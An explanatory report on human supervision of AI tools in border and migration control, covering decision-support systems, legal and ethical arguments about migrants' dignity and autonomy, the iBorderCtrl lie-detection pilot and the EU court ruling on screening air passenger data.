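# Human supervision of AI in border and migration control, and the dignity and autonomy of migrants

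## What human supervision of border AI means

Human supervision of AI in border and migration control means that people keep authority over the software governments use to identify travellers, sort applications and watch frontiers. In its most common form, an official and not a computer takes any decision that goes against a migrant. Its defenders say this protects the migrant's dignity and autonomy. The software varies a great deal. Some of it runs on machine learning, some on fixed rules that a programmer wrote years ago, and the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers both kinds. (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, is the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions.)

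A migrant can encounter most of these tools on one journey. Suppose a woman applies for a visa, flies to Europe and asks for asylum after she lands. This example combines tools from different countries, since no single country uses all of them.

Software may sort a traveler's application before any official opens it. *Artificial Intelligence and Migration* (2025), Petri Honkonen's report for the Council of Europe, describes online visa systems in Turkey and the United Kingdom in which AI separates standard applications from at-risk ones and immigration officers then examine the at-risk cases. The EU designed ETIAS, its travel permit for visitors who need no visa, to screen applications in a similar way. Once a traveler has a ticket, the airline sends the booking data to a national office called a Passenger Information Unit, which screens passengers against watchlists and risk profiles.

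At the airport she may use an e-gate, which *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) describes as working in three steps. The gate tests whether the passport is genuine, compares her face or fingerprints with the stored ones, and checks that her visa or other authorisation is valid. If the biometric comparison fails, a border officer checks her identity by hand. If all three checks pass, the gate opens and she may enter the country without having spoken to anyone.

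When a traveller is flagged as a risk, the officer who sees the flag decides, partly because of it, whether she can pass. The officer may send her to a second-line check, a longer inspection away from the queue, where another officer questions her and goes through her documents. If she asks for asylum, a caseworker interviews her, perhaps with software that transcribes or translates her words, and decides the claim. Germany uses dialect recognition to work out where applicants come from, and Britain has said it will give caseworkers automated summaries of key interviews, as AMES News reported in *Research exposes the dangers of using AI to process asylum seekers* (2025). In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a computerised risk assessment since 2013 to help decide whether to detain or release people waiting for a hearing.

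### What the systems produce

Yang and colleagues sort European border systems by purpose: checking identity, assessing risk, monitoring the border, and detecting lies or emotions, which authorities have so far only tested. Sorting them by the output an official receives is more useful for understanding supervision, because the output determines what the official can check it against.

An identity match is the easiest to check. The software measures how alike two faces are, which never makes a match certain, but the officer can compare the traveller with the photograph, ask for a second document or take fingerprints. A watchlist hit is harder to check, because the officer can find out whether the traveller is the person on the list but usually cannot tell whether that person belongs on it.

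Detection alerts come from equipment that monitors land and sea. McGregor and Molnar's *Digital Border Governance* (2023) gives the example of drones and infrared cameras that pick up movement near a border. An operator can check an alert by looking at the image or sending a patrol, and soon knows whether the equipment detected a person or a deer. But if the equipment misses a boat, there is no alert for anyone to review.

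Risk scores and flags are much harder to check. A score is an estimate that travellers who resemble this one overstay or commit fraud more often than others do. An officer can verify the facts behind it, such as a job or a bank balance, but nothing in the file can show that the estimate itself is wrong. Later events seldom show it either, because a traveller whom the officer turns away cannot prove that they would have gone home on time.

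A caseworker can check all of an asylum interview summary against the transcript or recording, but reading the transcript is the work the summary is meant to save. A caseworker who does not speak the applicant's language will also miss mistakes made by language tools. Honkonen mentions TraLitA, German transliteration software that performs poorly with Arabic dialects from outside the Levant.

Officials have almost nothing against which to check credibility signals, which purport to show whether someone is lying. If a traveller looks nervous, no other evidence shows whether she was lying or was nervous because a man in uniform was questioning her. *Artificial intelligence and migration* (2025), Honkonen's report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, says that iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that analysed travellers' biometrics and behaviour, was prone to false assessments.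 In the resolution that followed, the Assembly called for a ban on automated credibility assessment and emotion recognition on the ground that they lack scientific validity. A ban seems the right response, since adding an official does not help if the official has no evidence with which to test the output.

### Some terms

Most of these outputs are decision support, meaning a score, flag, match or summary that an official uses in making a decision. A solely automated decision is one that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and is made without meaningful human involvement. Meaningful involvement requires review by someone with the competence, information, time and authority to reach a different result. *Refugee protection in the artificial intelligence era*, published in 2022 by the London policy institute Chatham House, gives a similar list: the decision-maker's expertise,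 information from sources other than the AI, and the authority, in law and in practice, to reject the AI's output. A clerk who clicks "confirm" on each refusal without access to the file does not meet this test, so the refusals remain solely automated. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation is an override.

Some decisions against migrants are fully automated. In September 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the Department of Home Affairs had unlawfully cancelled a visa by an automated process, according to The Koala's *Home Affairs Confirms Computer-Assisted Processing Used in Student Visa System*.

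Two kinds of error matter throughout this report. The first is a false positive, in which a system wrongly flags or matches a person. Chatham House cites a UN warning that small error rates do great damage when a tool is used on large groups. Suppose software screens a million travellers, a hundred of whom are fugitives. If it flags 99 of the fugitives and 1 per cent of everyone else, it produces 9,999 false positives, and only about one flag in a hundred is correct. The second kind of error is automation bias, the human tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which lets false positives through.

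### In the loop, on the loop, in command

European officials get much of their language for supervision from an expert group that the European Commission set up. The group published a draft of its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in December 2018 and delivered a revised version in March 2019. The Commission took up the guidelines in a policy paper, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). "Human-centric", a key term that also appears as "human-centred" or "anthropocentric", expresses the view that AI must serve people and remain under human authority.

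The guidelines offered three ways to arrange that authority. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the experts thought was neither possible nor desirable in many settings. With a human on the loop, people intervene during design and monitor the system while it runs. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decides when and how to use it.

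In border control the terms have taken on a more practical sense. A human is in the loop when a person must act before the output takes effect on an individual. For example, software may recommend refusing a visa, but nothing happens until an officer signs. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as an officer does when supervising a row of e-gates. Humans are in command when they decide whether, where and for what purpose a system runs, and can withdraw it. A government does this when it refuses to buy lie detectors for its airports. One installation can combine these arrangements. An e-gate admits most people with an officer on the loop, but a traveller whose face fails the comparison goes to an officer who has to decide.

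"Supervision" can refer to three powers, which usually belong to different people. A visa officer can decide a single case. A duty manager may be able to stop a system that has started to go wrong. Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses this power for systems the Act classes as high-risk. A minister, an agency head or a parliament decides whether to deploy the system.

A state can carefully guard the power over single cases and neglect the other two powers. Britain's visa service did something like this when it used an algorithm to triage applications. Chatham House reports that the service withdrew the algorithm only after opponents had begun legal action to obtain it and test it for bias. The authorities denied that the tool was biased and maintained throughout that no decisions were solely automated. Even a conscientious officer could have done little about a biased triage tool, because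 an officer sees one file at a time. If software flags one nationality twice as often as it should, each flag may look reasonable. Only someone who can examine thousands of files would see the pattern, and that person also needs the authority to switch the tool off.

Much expert writing also concentrates on the officer. The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It acknowledges that oversight can begin before deployment, but focuses on real-time supervision, which it sees as the last chance to prevent harm. That is a fair reason, but this focus mostly leaves out the decision to deploy the system.

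### What governments promise, and what they want

Michael Pezzullo gave the best-known statement of the principle in 2018, when he was secretary of Australia's Department of Home Affairs. Chatham House quotes him as saying, "If you are denied a visa, you will be denied by a human officer." He called this the golden rule. He allowed that AI might prompt or assist the officer, and added that no machine should take away a right or entitlement unless the decision could be traced to an accountable human decision-maker. This second condition is looser than the golden rule, because a department can trace a decision to a responsible official even if that official never looked at the case.

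Seven years later the Department of Home Affairs repeated the promise to The Koala, a trade publication on international education. It said it had used computer-assisted processing for more than twenty years, including to grant student visas, but that a refusal "is never undertaken through computer-assisted processing". This is approve-only automation, in which a machine may approve a case but only a person may refuse it. Chatham House explains the reasoning, which is that an automated approval takes nothing away from anyone and so gives nobody a reason to seek review. The department went further in the 2025 version of its *AI Transparency Statement*, which it updated in March 2026. There it promised human monitoring, verification and intervention on all outputs of its AI systems, but did not explain how staff would manage that for every output.

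British officials have given a narrower assurance, for which Chatham House cites a 2019 High Court case. They said that immigration authorities do not use data-based risk profiling to make solely automated decisions and that their procedures keep a human in the loop. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together members of national parliaments, took the most general position, that AI should support human decision-making in migration and asylum but not replace it. It also accepted that AI may in some cases be safer and more effective than people alone, because it leaves less room for human error.

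Governments value AI partly for its consistency, since a program applies the same rule to every file, whenever it is processed. They also want speed. The Australian statement lists boosting productivity, registering applications automatically and moving passengers along among AI's uses, and Britain presents its interview summaries as a way to quicken asylum decisions. Many asylum systems are short of money and trained staff, so applicants would also gain from a smaller backlog. A third attraction is security. Home Affairs uses AI to identify risks and detect fraud, and Chatham House describes screening tools meant to "reduce the haystack" so that a limited number of border officers can concentrate on a few travellers.

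These aims conflict with careful supervision. An officer who rebuilds each case from the original evidence uses up the time the software saved, and one who often overrides the software loses some of the consistency it provided. A ministry that buys a tool to clear a backlog has reason to want reviews short. Good review is still possible, but someone has to fund the time it takes.

The promise that "a human decides" is also open to doubt, because it leaves out who shaped the decision. The Koala noted that the Australian reply does not make clear whether an officer who refuses a visa has weighed the merits or simply trusted a recommendation. The department did not confirm that it uses AI for student visas, but it did confirm that it uses "risk settings" to determine how much scrutiny a group of applicants receives. It does not publish the criteria for these settings, which apply before an officer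 reaches any refusal.

In the EDPS's general account, a decision-support system has already selected the data that matter and drawn inferences from them by the time an official sees the result. If the official then accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if the official formally makes the decision. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and to design the supervision accordingly.

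AI can shape the conditions of an asylum decision before a person decides the claim. Chatham House notes that in some jurisdictions, a flag for suspected false documents at the border can move an applicant into an accelerated procedure. Critics fault such procedures for weak procedural fairness. Researchers who followed the ICE detention tool through several administrations reported that officials changed its variables and weightings to suit the policy at the time, including the first Trump administration's "no release" policy, until the tool effectively could no longer recommend against detention.

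## Why human supervision is said to protect dignity and autonomy

One reason to put a person in charge of a border system is that the person may catch its mistakes. Many lawyers and ethicists go further. They hold that the state owes a migrant a human decision even when the machine is right. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state must not treat a person as a mere object.
2. A decision about her must therefore answer to her own case and to the reasons she gives.
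3. Only a person can listen to those reasons, answer them and bear responsibility for the result.
4. So a person must decide.

### From Kant to the visa desk

The idea that people are not objects owes most to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that we should never treat humanity, in ourselves or in others, merely as a means but always also as an end. This allows people to make use of each other, as a traveller does when an officer stamps her passport, but not to treat someone as if her own purposes and reasons counted for nothing. After 1945 German constitutional lawyers turned this principle into a test for governments, the "object formula", under which a state violates a person's dignity when it makes her a mere object of its actions. A visa system that refuses an applicant because of her data, and gives her no chance to say anything that could affect the decision, seems to fail that test.

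It is less clear whether a human officer would pass that test. *Beyond Noninstrumentalization*, a Kantian study of migrants' dignity, argues that the ban on using people as "mere means" is too narrow to capture what many migrants suffer. It focuses mainly on the "hostile environment", in which a state denies people any formal right to stay or work and so demeans them as ends in themselves. An officer may listen patiently to a migrant and still apply such a rule, because human supervision affects how a state applies its rules but does not change them.

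Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, defends the link between dignity and judging each case individually in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). He defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. Machine learning cannot do this because it works by generalising. For example, a single, unemployed woman of 24 might want a visa for her sister's wedding and need to be home within the week to look after her father. A model would group her with earlier applicants who were young, single and unemployed, some of whom overstayed. The developers could add a field for dependent parents, but that would only move her into a smaller group. An officer can ask about her father, check the answer and decide whether it is enough to grant the visa. Binns accepts that this makes decisions less consistent, since two officers may give her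 father's needs different weight.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) sets a less demanding standard, based on how well a rule fits the individual, how uncertain its result is for her, and how much harm the decision could do. The standard does not require a person at the moment of decision. A rule could probably meet it when sorting passengers into airport queues, but would be far less likely to meet it in asylum cases, where the uncertainty is great and a mistake can send someone back to torture.

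An example from American welfare illustrates the case for a human listener. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's account of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check. The check had flagged her in error, and this came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh and may never be. They argue that when an agency relies on whatever it can count, it changes the nature of the decision.

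The need for someone to listen and bear responsibility does not by itself show that a person must make the first decision. A person could listen on appeal, after a machine has decided, and the minister who approved the software could bear responsibility. Migration provides a further reason for a person to decide at the outset, because a later hearing often comes too late. A successful appeal does little for a traveller whom the border police have already put on a return flight, or an asylum seeker who is back in the country she fled.

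### What the law says about dignity

Article 1 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights declares that human dignity is inviolable and must be respected and protected. The rest of the Charter's opening chapter covers the right to life, the integrity of the person, torture and degrading treatment, and slavery and trafficking. The chapter does not specify who must take an official decision. Brownsword (2021) observes in *Migrants, State Responsibilities, and Human Dignity* that it also contains nothing directly about migrants.

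A court may decide a migrant's case without considering dignity. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice heard *X and X v Belgium*, about a family who had asked for visas on humanitarian grounds. The Advocate General, who advises the judges, thought the EU Charter's dignity provisions bound the Belgian authorities when they decided on the visas. The judges held that the EU's Visa Code did not cover such a request and did not go on to consider the Charter.

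Article 7 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires each party to adopt or maintain measures that respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the life cycle of an AI system. The convention's explanatory report adds that AI should not reduce people to data points, and that autonomy includes control over how AI affects one's life. Article 7 does not require that a person make any particular decision, but a separate article calls for oversight suited to the context and the risks.

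The Council opened the convention for signature in September 2024. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and then only for those that have ratified. It also lets governments exclude activities that protect their national security interests. This is a large exception for migration, which governments often describe as a security matter.

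These texts do not define dignity, and people on opposite sides of an argument often invoke it. Brownsword describes one tradition in which dignity means the right to make one's own choices, and another in which it limits those choices, for example by forbidding the sale of the human body. Some lawyers would drop the word. Huq cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five different senses.

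Brownsword instead asks how serious a failure of dignity is, and ranks a state's responsibilities in three tiers, with a higher tier always taking priority over a lower one. The first tier covers the conditions that any human being needs to live, make choices and act morally. Every state must protect these for everyone and may not sacrifice them for other goals. The second tier covers the values by which a particular community defines itself. The third covers ordinary interests, which a government may balance against one another.

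He then asks whether the lack of a human touch would offend against dignity, and at which level, if a state automated its border controls or had robots police them. He does not settle the question, but treats it as a choice between the two lower tiers. Either human decision-making is part of the kind of community a nation wants to be, or it is a preference to balance against shorter queues.

On Brownsword's account, anyone, citizen or not, can hold a state directly to its top-tier duties. Below that tier, citizens can make direct claims, but claims on behalf of migrants are only indirect. So if a human decision at the border is only a European value, migrants depend on Europeans to insist on it for them. If it is only a preference, the government has fairly wide discretion.

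It arguably belongs higher, at least sometimes. Brownsword's top tier includes the conditions people need to make plans and follow rules. Someone who cannot find out why a state keeps refusing her, or what she could do differently, lacks those conditions in an important part of her life. But she needs an explanation and a chance to respond, and a human signature on the refusal may not give her either.

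### Whose autonomy?

Policy documents often conflate two kinds of autonomy. The official's autonomy is the freedom to reach an independent judgement, and a system threatens it when its scores lead officials to stop thinking for themselves. The migrant's autonomy is her ability to run her own life. At the border, that means knowing what the state has done with her data, being able to contest the result, having some real choice about taking part, and keeping her thoughts to herself. The European Commission's expert group placed both under the heading "human agency and oversight", which makes it easy to assume that strengthening or weakening one does the same to the other.

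An officer can easily use his own judgement without giving the applicant reasons or a chance to respond. For example, a visa officer who distrusts the software might read every page of an application, disregard a low risk score and refuse the visa because he doubts the applicant's story. The applicant might then receive a standard letter that does not mention the score, explain his doubts or give her a chance to answer them.

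Travellers can also keep their dignity and autonomy when no official assesses them. Suppose an airport lets travellers choose between an e-gate and a staffed desk, publishes the rules that the gate applies, and tells anyone the gate turns away which check failed and how to correct the problem. No official assesses a traveller who passes through the gate, but she knows what is happening, chose it, and can challenge it.

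Training officers to resist a machine's advice is worthwhile, but it protects a migrant only if the officer then uses that independence to listen to her. Notice, stated reasons, access to her file and a working appeal process protect her more directly, whether a person or a program made the decision.

### Thoughts, profiles and second-class rights

Rinaldi and Teo (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Border and Migration Control*, give the most detailed account of what migrants could lose. They accept the common concerns about privacy, discrimination and data protection, and argue that border AI also does deeper harm.

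Rinaldi and Teo begin with freedom of thought, which Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. States may restrict how people express a religion or belief, but may not interfere with their inner thoughts and beliefs, which lawyers call the *forum internum*. Emotion detectors target this inner sphere by attributing an intention to a traveller from signs such as a tremor in the voice or sweat, before she has done anything. Criminal law normally requires a guilty act as well as a guilty mind, and Rinaldi and Teo fear that border systems will require only a guess about the mind.

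Existing case law is of little help, because the European Court of Human Rights has applied Article 9 mostly to religion. The court protects views only when they reach "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion, and importance", and a flash of fear in front of a camera is not a view. Rinaldi and Teo want the court to extend Article 9 to emotions and unconscious reactions, starting from *Sinan Işık v Turkey* (2010), where the court recognised a right not to disclose one's religion. They also cite René Cassin, a drafter of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, who argued in 1948 that inner freedom needs legal protection because it can be attacked indirectly.

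Their argument is inconsistent about whether software can infer mental processes with increasing precision or only purports to. The evidence on lie detection supports only the second claim, and software that guesses wrong has not revealed anyone's thoughts. But the legal claim does not depend on accuracy. The lawyer Susie Alegre, whom they cite, divides freedom of thought into the rights not to reveal one's thoughts, not to have them manipulated and not to be penalised for them. If a program misreads a traveller's face and she is questioned for an hour as a result, she has been penalised for a thought she did not have.

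The second kind of damage is disempowerment. Human rights law works largely by letting individuals bring claims against a state, and a person can do this only if she knows roughly what happened to her. Border systems make that difficult because they draw on several databases at once. Yang and colleagues describe EU plans to connect these databases more closely, with a portal that searches many of them together and a detector that looks for several identities linked to the same fingerprints or face. The result is a profile that changes whenever new data arrive. The profile consists largely of inferences, so a traveller whose personal data are all accurate may have nothing specific to correct.

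The profile also describes a group more than it describes her. Software may sort her with people who share some pattern of bookings, addresses and travel dates, an unnamed group whose members do not know they belong to it. Rinaldi and Teo add that even if engineers made a model easier to explain, border agencies would still keep its workings confidential so that people could not learn to evade it.

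Rinaldi and Teo argue that even if human rights were meant only to set a minimum that prevents the worst abuses, and not to empower everyone, that minimum exists to protect dignity, which includes governing one's own life. Their argument is sound, but it does not establish how much secrecy is too much, and some secrecy about watchlists is hard to avoid.

Rinaldi and Teo's third charge is that states have politicised dignity, so that everyone has it equally in theory but migrants get a reduced version in practice. They point out that the EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but not at borders, where the imbalance of power is greater. The EU has also merged migration databases with policing databases. The Act's risk categories group asylum seekers with tourists, although states owe refugees special duties, above all the duty not to return them to persecution.

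Rinaldi and Teo make the same charge against the way machines define a normal traveller. Body scanners single out people whose bodies do not fit the male or female template, and systems have flagged disabled people for extra attention. Something similar can happen without any political purpose. Yang and colleagues note that fingerprint readers may work badly for children and for people with worn fingertips. In these cases an officer usually has to intervene, and the traveller has to explain their body while others walk through. Having a human in the loop is therefore itself part of the unequal treatment.

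Rinaldi and Teo also worry that people placed in a nameless statistical group cannot find each other to organise resistance. They contrast this with the suffragettes, who could organise because women knew that they were women and that the law excluded them. The worry is slightly overstated, since campaigners forced Britain to withdraw its visa algorithm. But those campaigners could organise around nationality, a category that everyone recognises. A tool that sorted people by less familiar patterns would be harder to fight.

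An officer who reviews individual cases can do little about most of this. He cannot undo the profiling and may not be allowed to disclose it. Rinaldi and Teo therefore recommend human rights impact assessments, a say for migrants and refugees in how governments design and use the systems, and bans on systems that threaten dignity disproportionately. The humans in command are responsible for these measures.

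### Objections to the dignity argument

Officials can be cruel, and some discriminate. Huq argues that the dignity argument for human supervision simply assumes that a person will respect us more than a machine would. In systems that process people in bulk, the opposite may be true. An applicant might well prefer a machine's indifference to having to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her within minutes and may dislike her or people like her.

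Some people would rather deal with a human than a machine. Brownsword recalls Richard, a severely disabled man interviewed by the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who preferred even unpleasant, sadistic human carers to robots because being with a person made him feel that he was still alive. Huq cites a 2018 study by Binns and colleagues in which some people thought it unfair for an algorithm to make an important decision from past data. Such preferences deserve some weight, but they vary from person to person, and a frightened asylum seeker may not share Richard's.

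Solove and Matsumi reply more convincingly that bad human decisions do not make machines fit to make moral decisions. A traveller can also complain about a hostile officer and ask for another one, whereas biased software will treat her the same way at every desk. But an auditor can measure the software's bias by running ten thousand test files through it, and could never do this with an officer. On balance, the objection defeats the claim that human contact is dignified in itself, but it does not remove the need for a person who can consider reasons that the software has no field for.

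Huq goes further, arguing that a good machine decision may respect people more than a human one. He would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In the statistical sense, a risk score is well calibrated if about 10 per cent of the people it rates at 10 per cent go on to do what it predicts. Huq uses the term more broadly, to require that the system also satisfy standards of due process, privacy and equality that people can enforce in court.

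Huq's main reason is that human reviewers add errors as well as removing them. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which were in effect a simple algorithm on paper. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. He concludes that we should look at all the errors a system makes, with and without review, and not only at cases like Catherine Taylor's, where a reviewer corrects the error.

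He is also sceptical of review that covers only unfavourable results. People whom the machine refused correctly will appeal along with those it refused wrongly, and a reviewer cannot reliably tell them apart. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* illustrates this with school grades. If the parents who challenge correct low grades are mostly wealthy, and fallible reviewers give way, the number of wrong grades rises. This objection is weaker against approve-only automation, where an applicant gets a review without having to appeal. The officer may still overturn correct refusals, but for a short visit that mistake usually does the state little harm, while a wrongful refusal can harm the applicant greatly.

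Calibration is also unusually hard at a border, because refused travellers cannot prove a score wrong. If a visa office refuses everyone whom its software rates above a 30 per cent risk of overstaying, it learns how the people below that line behaved, but not how those above it would have behaved. The office therefore cannot test the refusals that a migrant would want to challenge unless it admits some high-risk applicants at random, which few ministers would agree to.

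Huq sets his own limits on the use of machines, and they exclude much of migration law. He would not use machines where there is no suitable quantity to predict, or where the decision involves moral judgement. Under these limits a machine could match a face to a passport, because whether they match is a fact that staff can often establish. Both limits rule out asylum claims. If a state protects a woman and she never goes home, nothing that happens later will show whether her fear was well founded, and deciding how much doubt to resolve in her favour is a moral question.

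A third objection accepts that people should decide but doubts that they do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that they give governments a false sense of security. People often cannot do the checking the policies expect, yet their presence makes a faulty tool look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility, since there is always an official to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

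Human supervision can let both the department and the officer avoid responsibility, although it is meant to make someone answerable for each decision. An officer who signs two hundred refusals a day did not choose the software or the time limit and cannot test the scores. If a refusal proves unlawful, the department can blame the officer, who can in turn blame the system.

Defenders of supervision can answer that this describes bad supervision, and that the solution is meaningful human involvement. That is reasonable, but it puts the burden of proof on the agency. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start. This would leave a record of who decided what and place responsibility with people senior enough to change the system.

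The last objection concerns consent. Autonomy normally includes the freedom to say no, but a migrant who declines a fingerprint scan or an automated interview may lose her only way into the country. La Fors and Meissner (2022), in *Contesting border artificial intelligence*, ask whether migrants could ever have reason to trust systems they depend on so heavily. They answer with a thought experiment in which they imagine designing border AI through guidance ethics, a method that begins by studying where and how a technology will operate. The method then brings together everyone the technology affects, including border guards, developers, officials and migrants, and turns the values they express into options for design, policy and training.

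La Fors and Meissner conclude that the exercise would not produce a trustworthy version of today's biometric systems. They argue that regulators focus on whether a system is safe in the sense of running as intended, and neglect whether migrants are safe from it. In their view, technology designed around migrants' needs would be entirely different and start from the premise that migration is not a societal problem.

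Few governments accept that premise, and someone who thinks states may control their borders can consistently reject it. The narrower point about consent is harder to dismiss. Travellers have a real choice to use a staffed desk only if doing so does not arouse suspicion or make them miss a connecting flight. Visa and asylum applicants usually have no alternative. Where people cannot refuse, the case for supervision has to rest on whether it helps them get an explanation and appeal afterwards, and on whether they or their representatives had a say before the system was introduced.

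### iBorderCtrl: a machine that looked for lies

The EU-funded lie-detection project iBorderCtrl had all these difficulties. It ran from 2016 to 2019, with trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, and never went beyond the pilot phase. A traveller would register at home, in front of a webcam, while an animated border guard asked her questions about herself and her trip. Software tracked tiny movements of her face, which the developers called micro-gestures, and neural networks estimated how likely she was to be lying. The system combined this estimate with checks on her documents and other data to produce a risk score for the officer at the crossing.

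The published evidence was thin. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (2018) describes an early test of the lie detector by its developers, O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues. About thirty volunteers acted out an airport scene in which they packed a suitcase and then answered the animated guard's questions, some truthfully and some not. The detector was right roughly three-quarters of the time. The volunteers had little to fear, even those who had been asked to lie. Rinaldi and Teo stress that migrants and asylum seekers live with fear, exhaustion and the constant threat of rejection, any of which might show in their faces.

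Ryan Gallagher and Ludovica Jona tried the system for The Intercept in 2019 and described the test in *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers*. Jona answered 16 questions honestly at the border between Serbia and Hungary. The system judged four of her answers false, an error rate of one in four, and a Hungarian policeman told her that it recommended further checks. She saw her results only after making a formal request under data protection law.

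The project's defenders relied on the human in the loop, saying that the software would only advise and a border guard would make the decision. This view is more plausible than it may sound. Officers have always judged travellers by their manner, with no test of accuracy, and a false alarm might lead only to a few extra questions for an honest traveller. If the officer then finds nothing wrong, the traveller can continue.

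Critics doubt that an officer could correct the system's errors, since he has nothing to check a credibility score against. Asking more questions may make the traveller more nervous and so seem to confirm the score. A computer's score also looks like a measurement, whereas an officer knows when he is acting on a hunch. On Rinaldi and Teo's account of freedom of thought, the intrusion is complete once the software has scored the traveller's face, so overriding the score later cannot prevent it. In 2021, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board called for a ban on using AI to infer people's emotions, partly on grounds of dignity. EU legislators instead listed border polygraphs as high-risk systems in the AI Act.

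It was also difficult to find out whether the system worked. In 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's Research Executive Agency for the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The agency released only some of them, and he sued in 2019 (case T-158/19). In 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour. The agency had to reconsider its refusal to release material about such technologies in general, but could withhold assessments of the particular system to protect the companies' commercial interests. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023 (C-135/22 P). A traveller disputing her score would have needed much the same documents, as would an officer deciding how far to trust it.

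## The EU court ruling on air passenger data: human review of every match

iBorderCtrl never got past its trials, but EU states already run software over the bookings of almost everyone who flies into or out of the Union. They do so under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), usually called the PNR Directive. A passenger name record, or PNR, is the file an airline keeps on a booking. States may search these files for people involved in terrorism or serious crime, provided that a member of staff reviews every match before the police receive it. In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the Directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), and its reasoning leaned heavily on that review.

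### From booking to match

Suppose a student in Lagos gets a late place at a university in Brussels and, three days before her flight, pays cash for a ticket at a travel agency. Her booking holds her name, route, contact details, means of payment and baggage, and no one has verified any of it. The airline collects these details for its own business and need not ask her for more, but it must send what it has to Belgium's Passenger Information Unit. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which reviewed the Directive's first two years, says the data arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure, which gives the police time to prepare an arrest.

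The unit's software first looks for the student in databases. These include the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on wanted and missing people, and Interpol's list of stolen and lost travel documents. It can then test her booking against "pre-determined criteria", which staff write using past investigations and intelligence to find suspects the police do not yet know. The Commission's example is a passenger on a route popular with drug traffickers who bought a ticket at the last moment and paid in cash. Other criteria flag baggage that does not match the length of the stay, or a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose.

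If either comparison produces a result, or "hit", Article 6(5) requires someone to review it individually "by non-automated means". The unit passes the hit to the police or another authority only if the reviewer confirms it. That authority then decides whether to act, perhaps by questioning the student when she lands. Article 7(6) forbids it to take any decision that significantly affects her solely because of the automated processing. The Directive therefore requires a person to be involved both in the unit and in the authority that receives the match.

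The reviewer's options depend on which comparison produced the hit. If the software has confused the student with a wanted woman of the same name, a date of birth or passport number may settle the matter. But if she fits a drug courier's profile, there is no mix-up to find, because she did book late and pay cash. The reviewer can look for contrary signs, such as a return ticket for the end of term, but nothing in a booking can show that she is not carrying drugs.

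The Directive is a policing law, and the Court refused to let states use PNR data to improve border controls. Kuşkonmaz (2026), in *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement*, argues that policing and border control are hard to keep separate. The data exist because someone plans to cross a border, and some states have let immigration and customs authorities receive them along with the police. EU citizens have some extra protection because the screening may not restrict their right of free movement any further than EU law already allows. The student does not have that right, so a reviewer's mistake could do her more harm.

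### What the Court decided

In Belgium, a human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the national law implementing the Directive. Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether the Directive itself breached the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU Charter. The judges accepted that the interference with these rights was serious, and in paragraph 111 they described the system as continuous, untargeted and systematic surveillance. They upheld the Directive by interpreting it narrowly. According to the press release, the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), states must limit their powers under the Directive to what is strictly necessary. The legal scholar Christian Thönnes titled his commentary on the ruling *A Directive altered beyond recognition* (2022).

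In paragraph 106, the Court observed that an automated analysis of unverified data will always have some margin of error. It cited the Commission's review as evidence that at least five out of six people the software identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out, on individual review, to be incorrect matches.

The Commission's percentages come close to that. In 2018 the software flagged 0.25 per cent of passengers and reviewers passed on 0.04 per cent. In 2019 the shares were 0.59 and 0.11 per cent. Reviewers therefore rejected about 84 per cent of hits in 2018 and 81 per cent in 2019, so "at least five out of six" is slightly too high for 2019. The Commission presented these figures as good news because they meant that the police never received the data of the vast majority of travellers.

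Neither reading shows how many of the people whose matches reviewers confirmed were criminals. A confirmed match means only that a reviewer thought the passenger worth examining. The Commission also found that police in some states told the units little about what happened next, citing confidentiality, data protection or open investigations. If the reviewers' rejections were mostly right, the true share of mistakes among all hits was probably higher than five in six.

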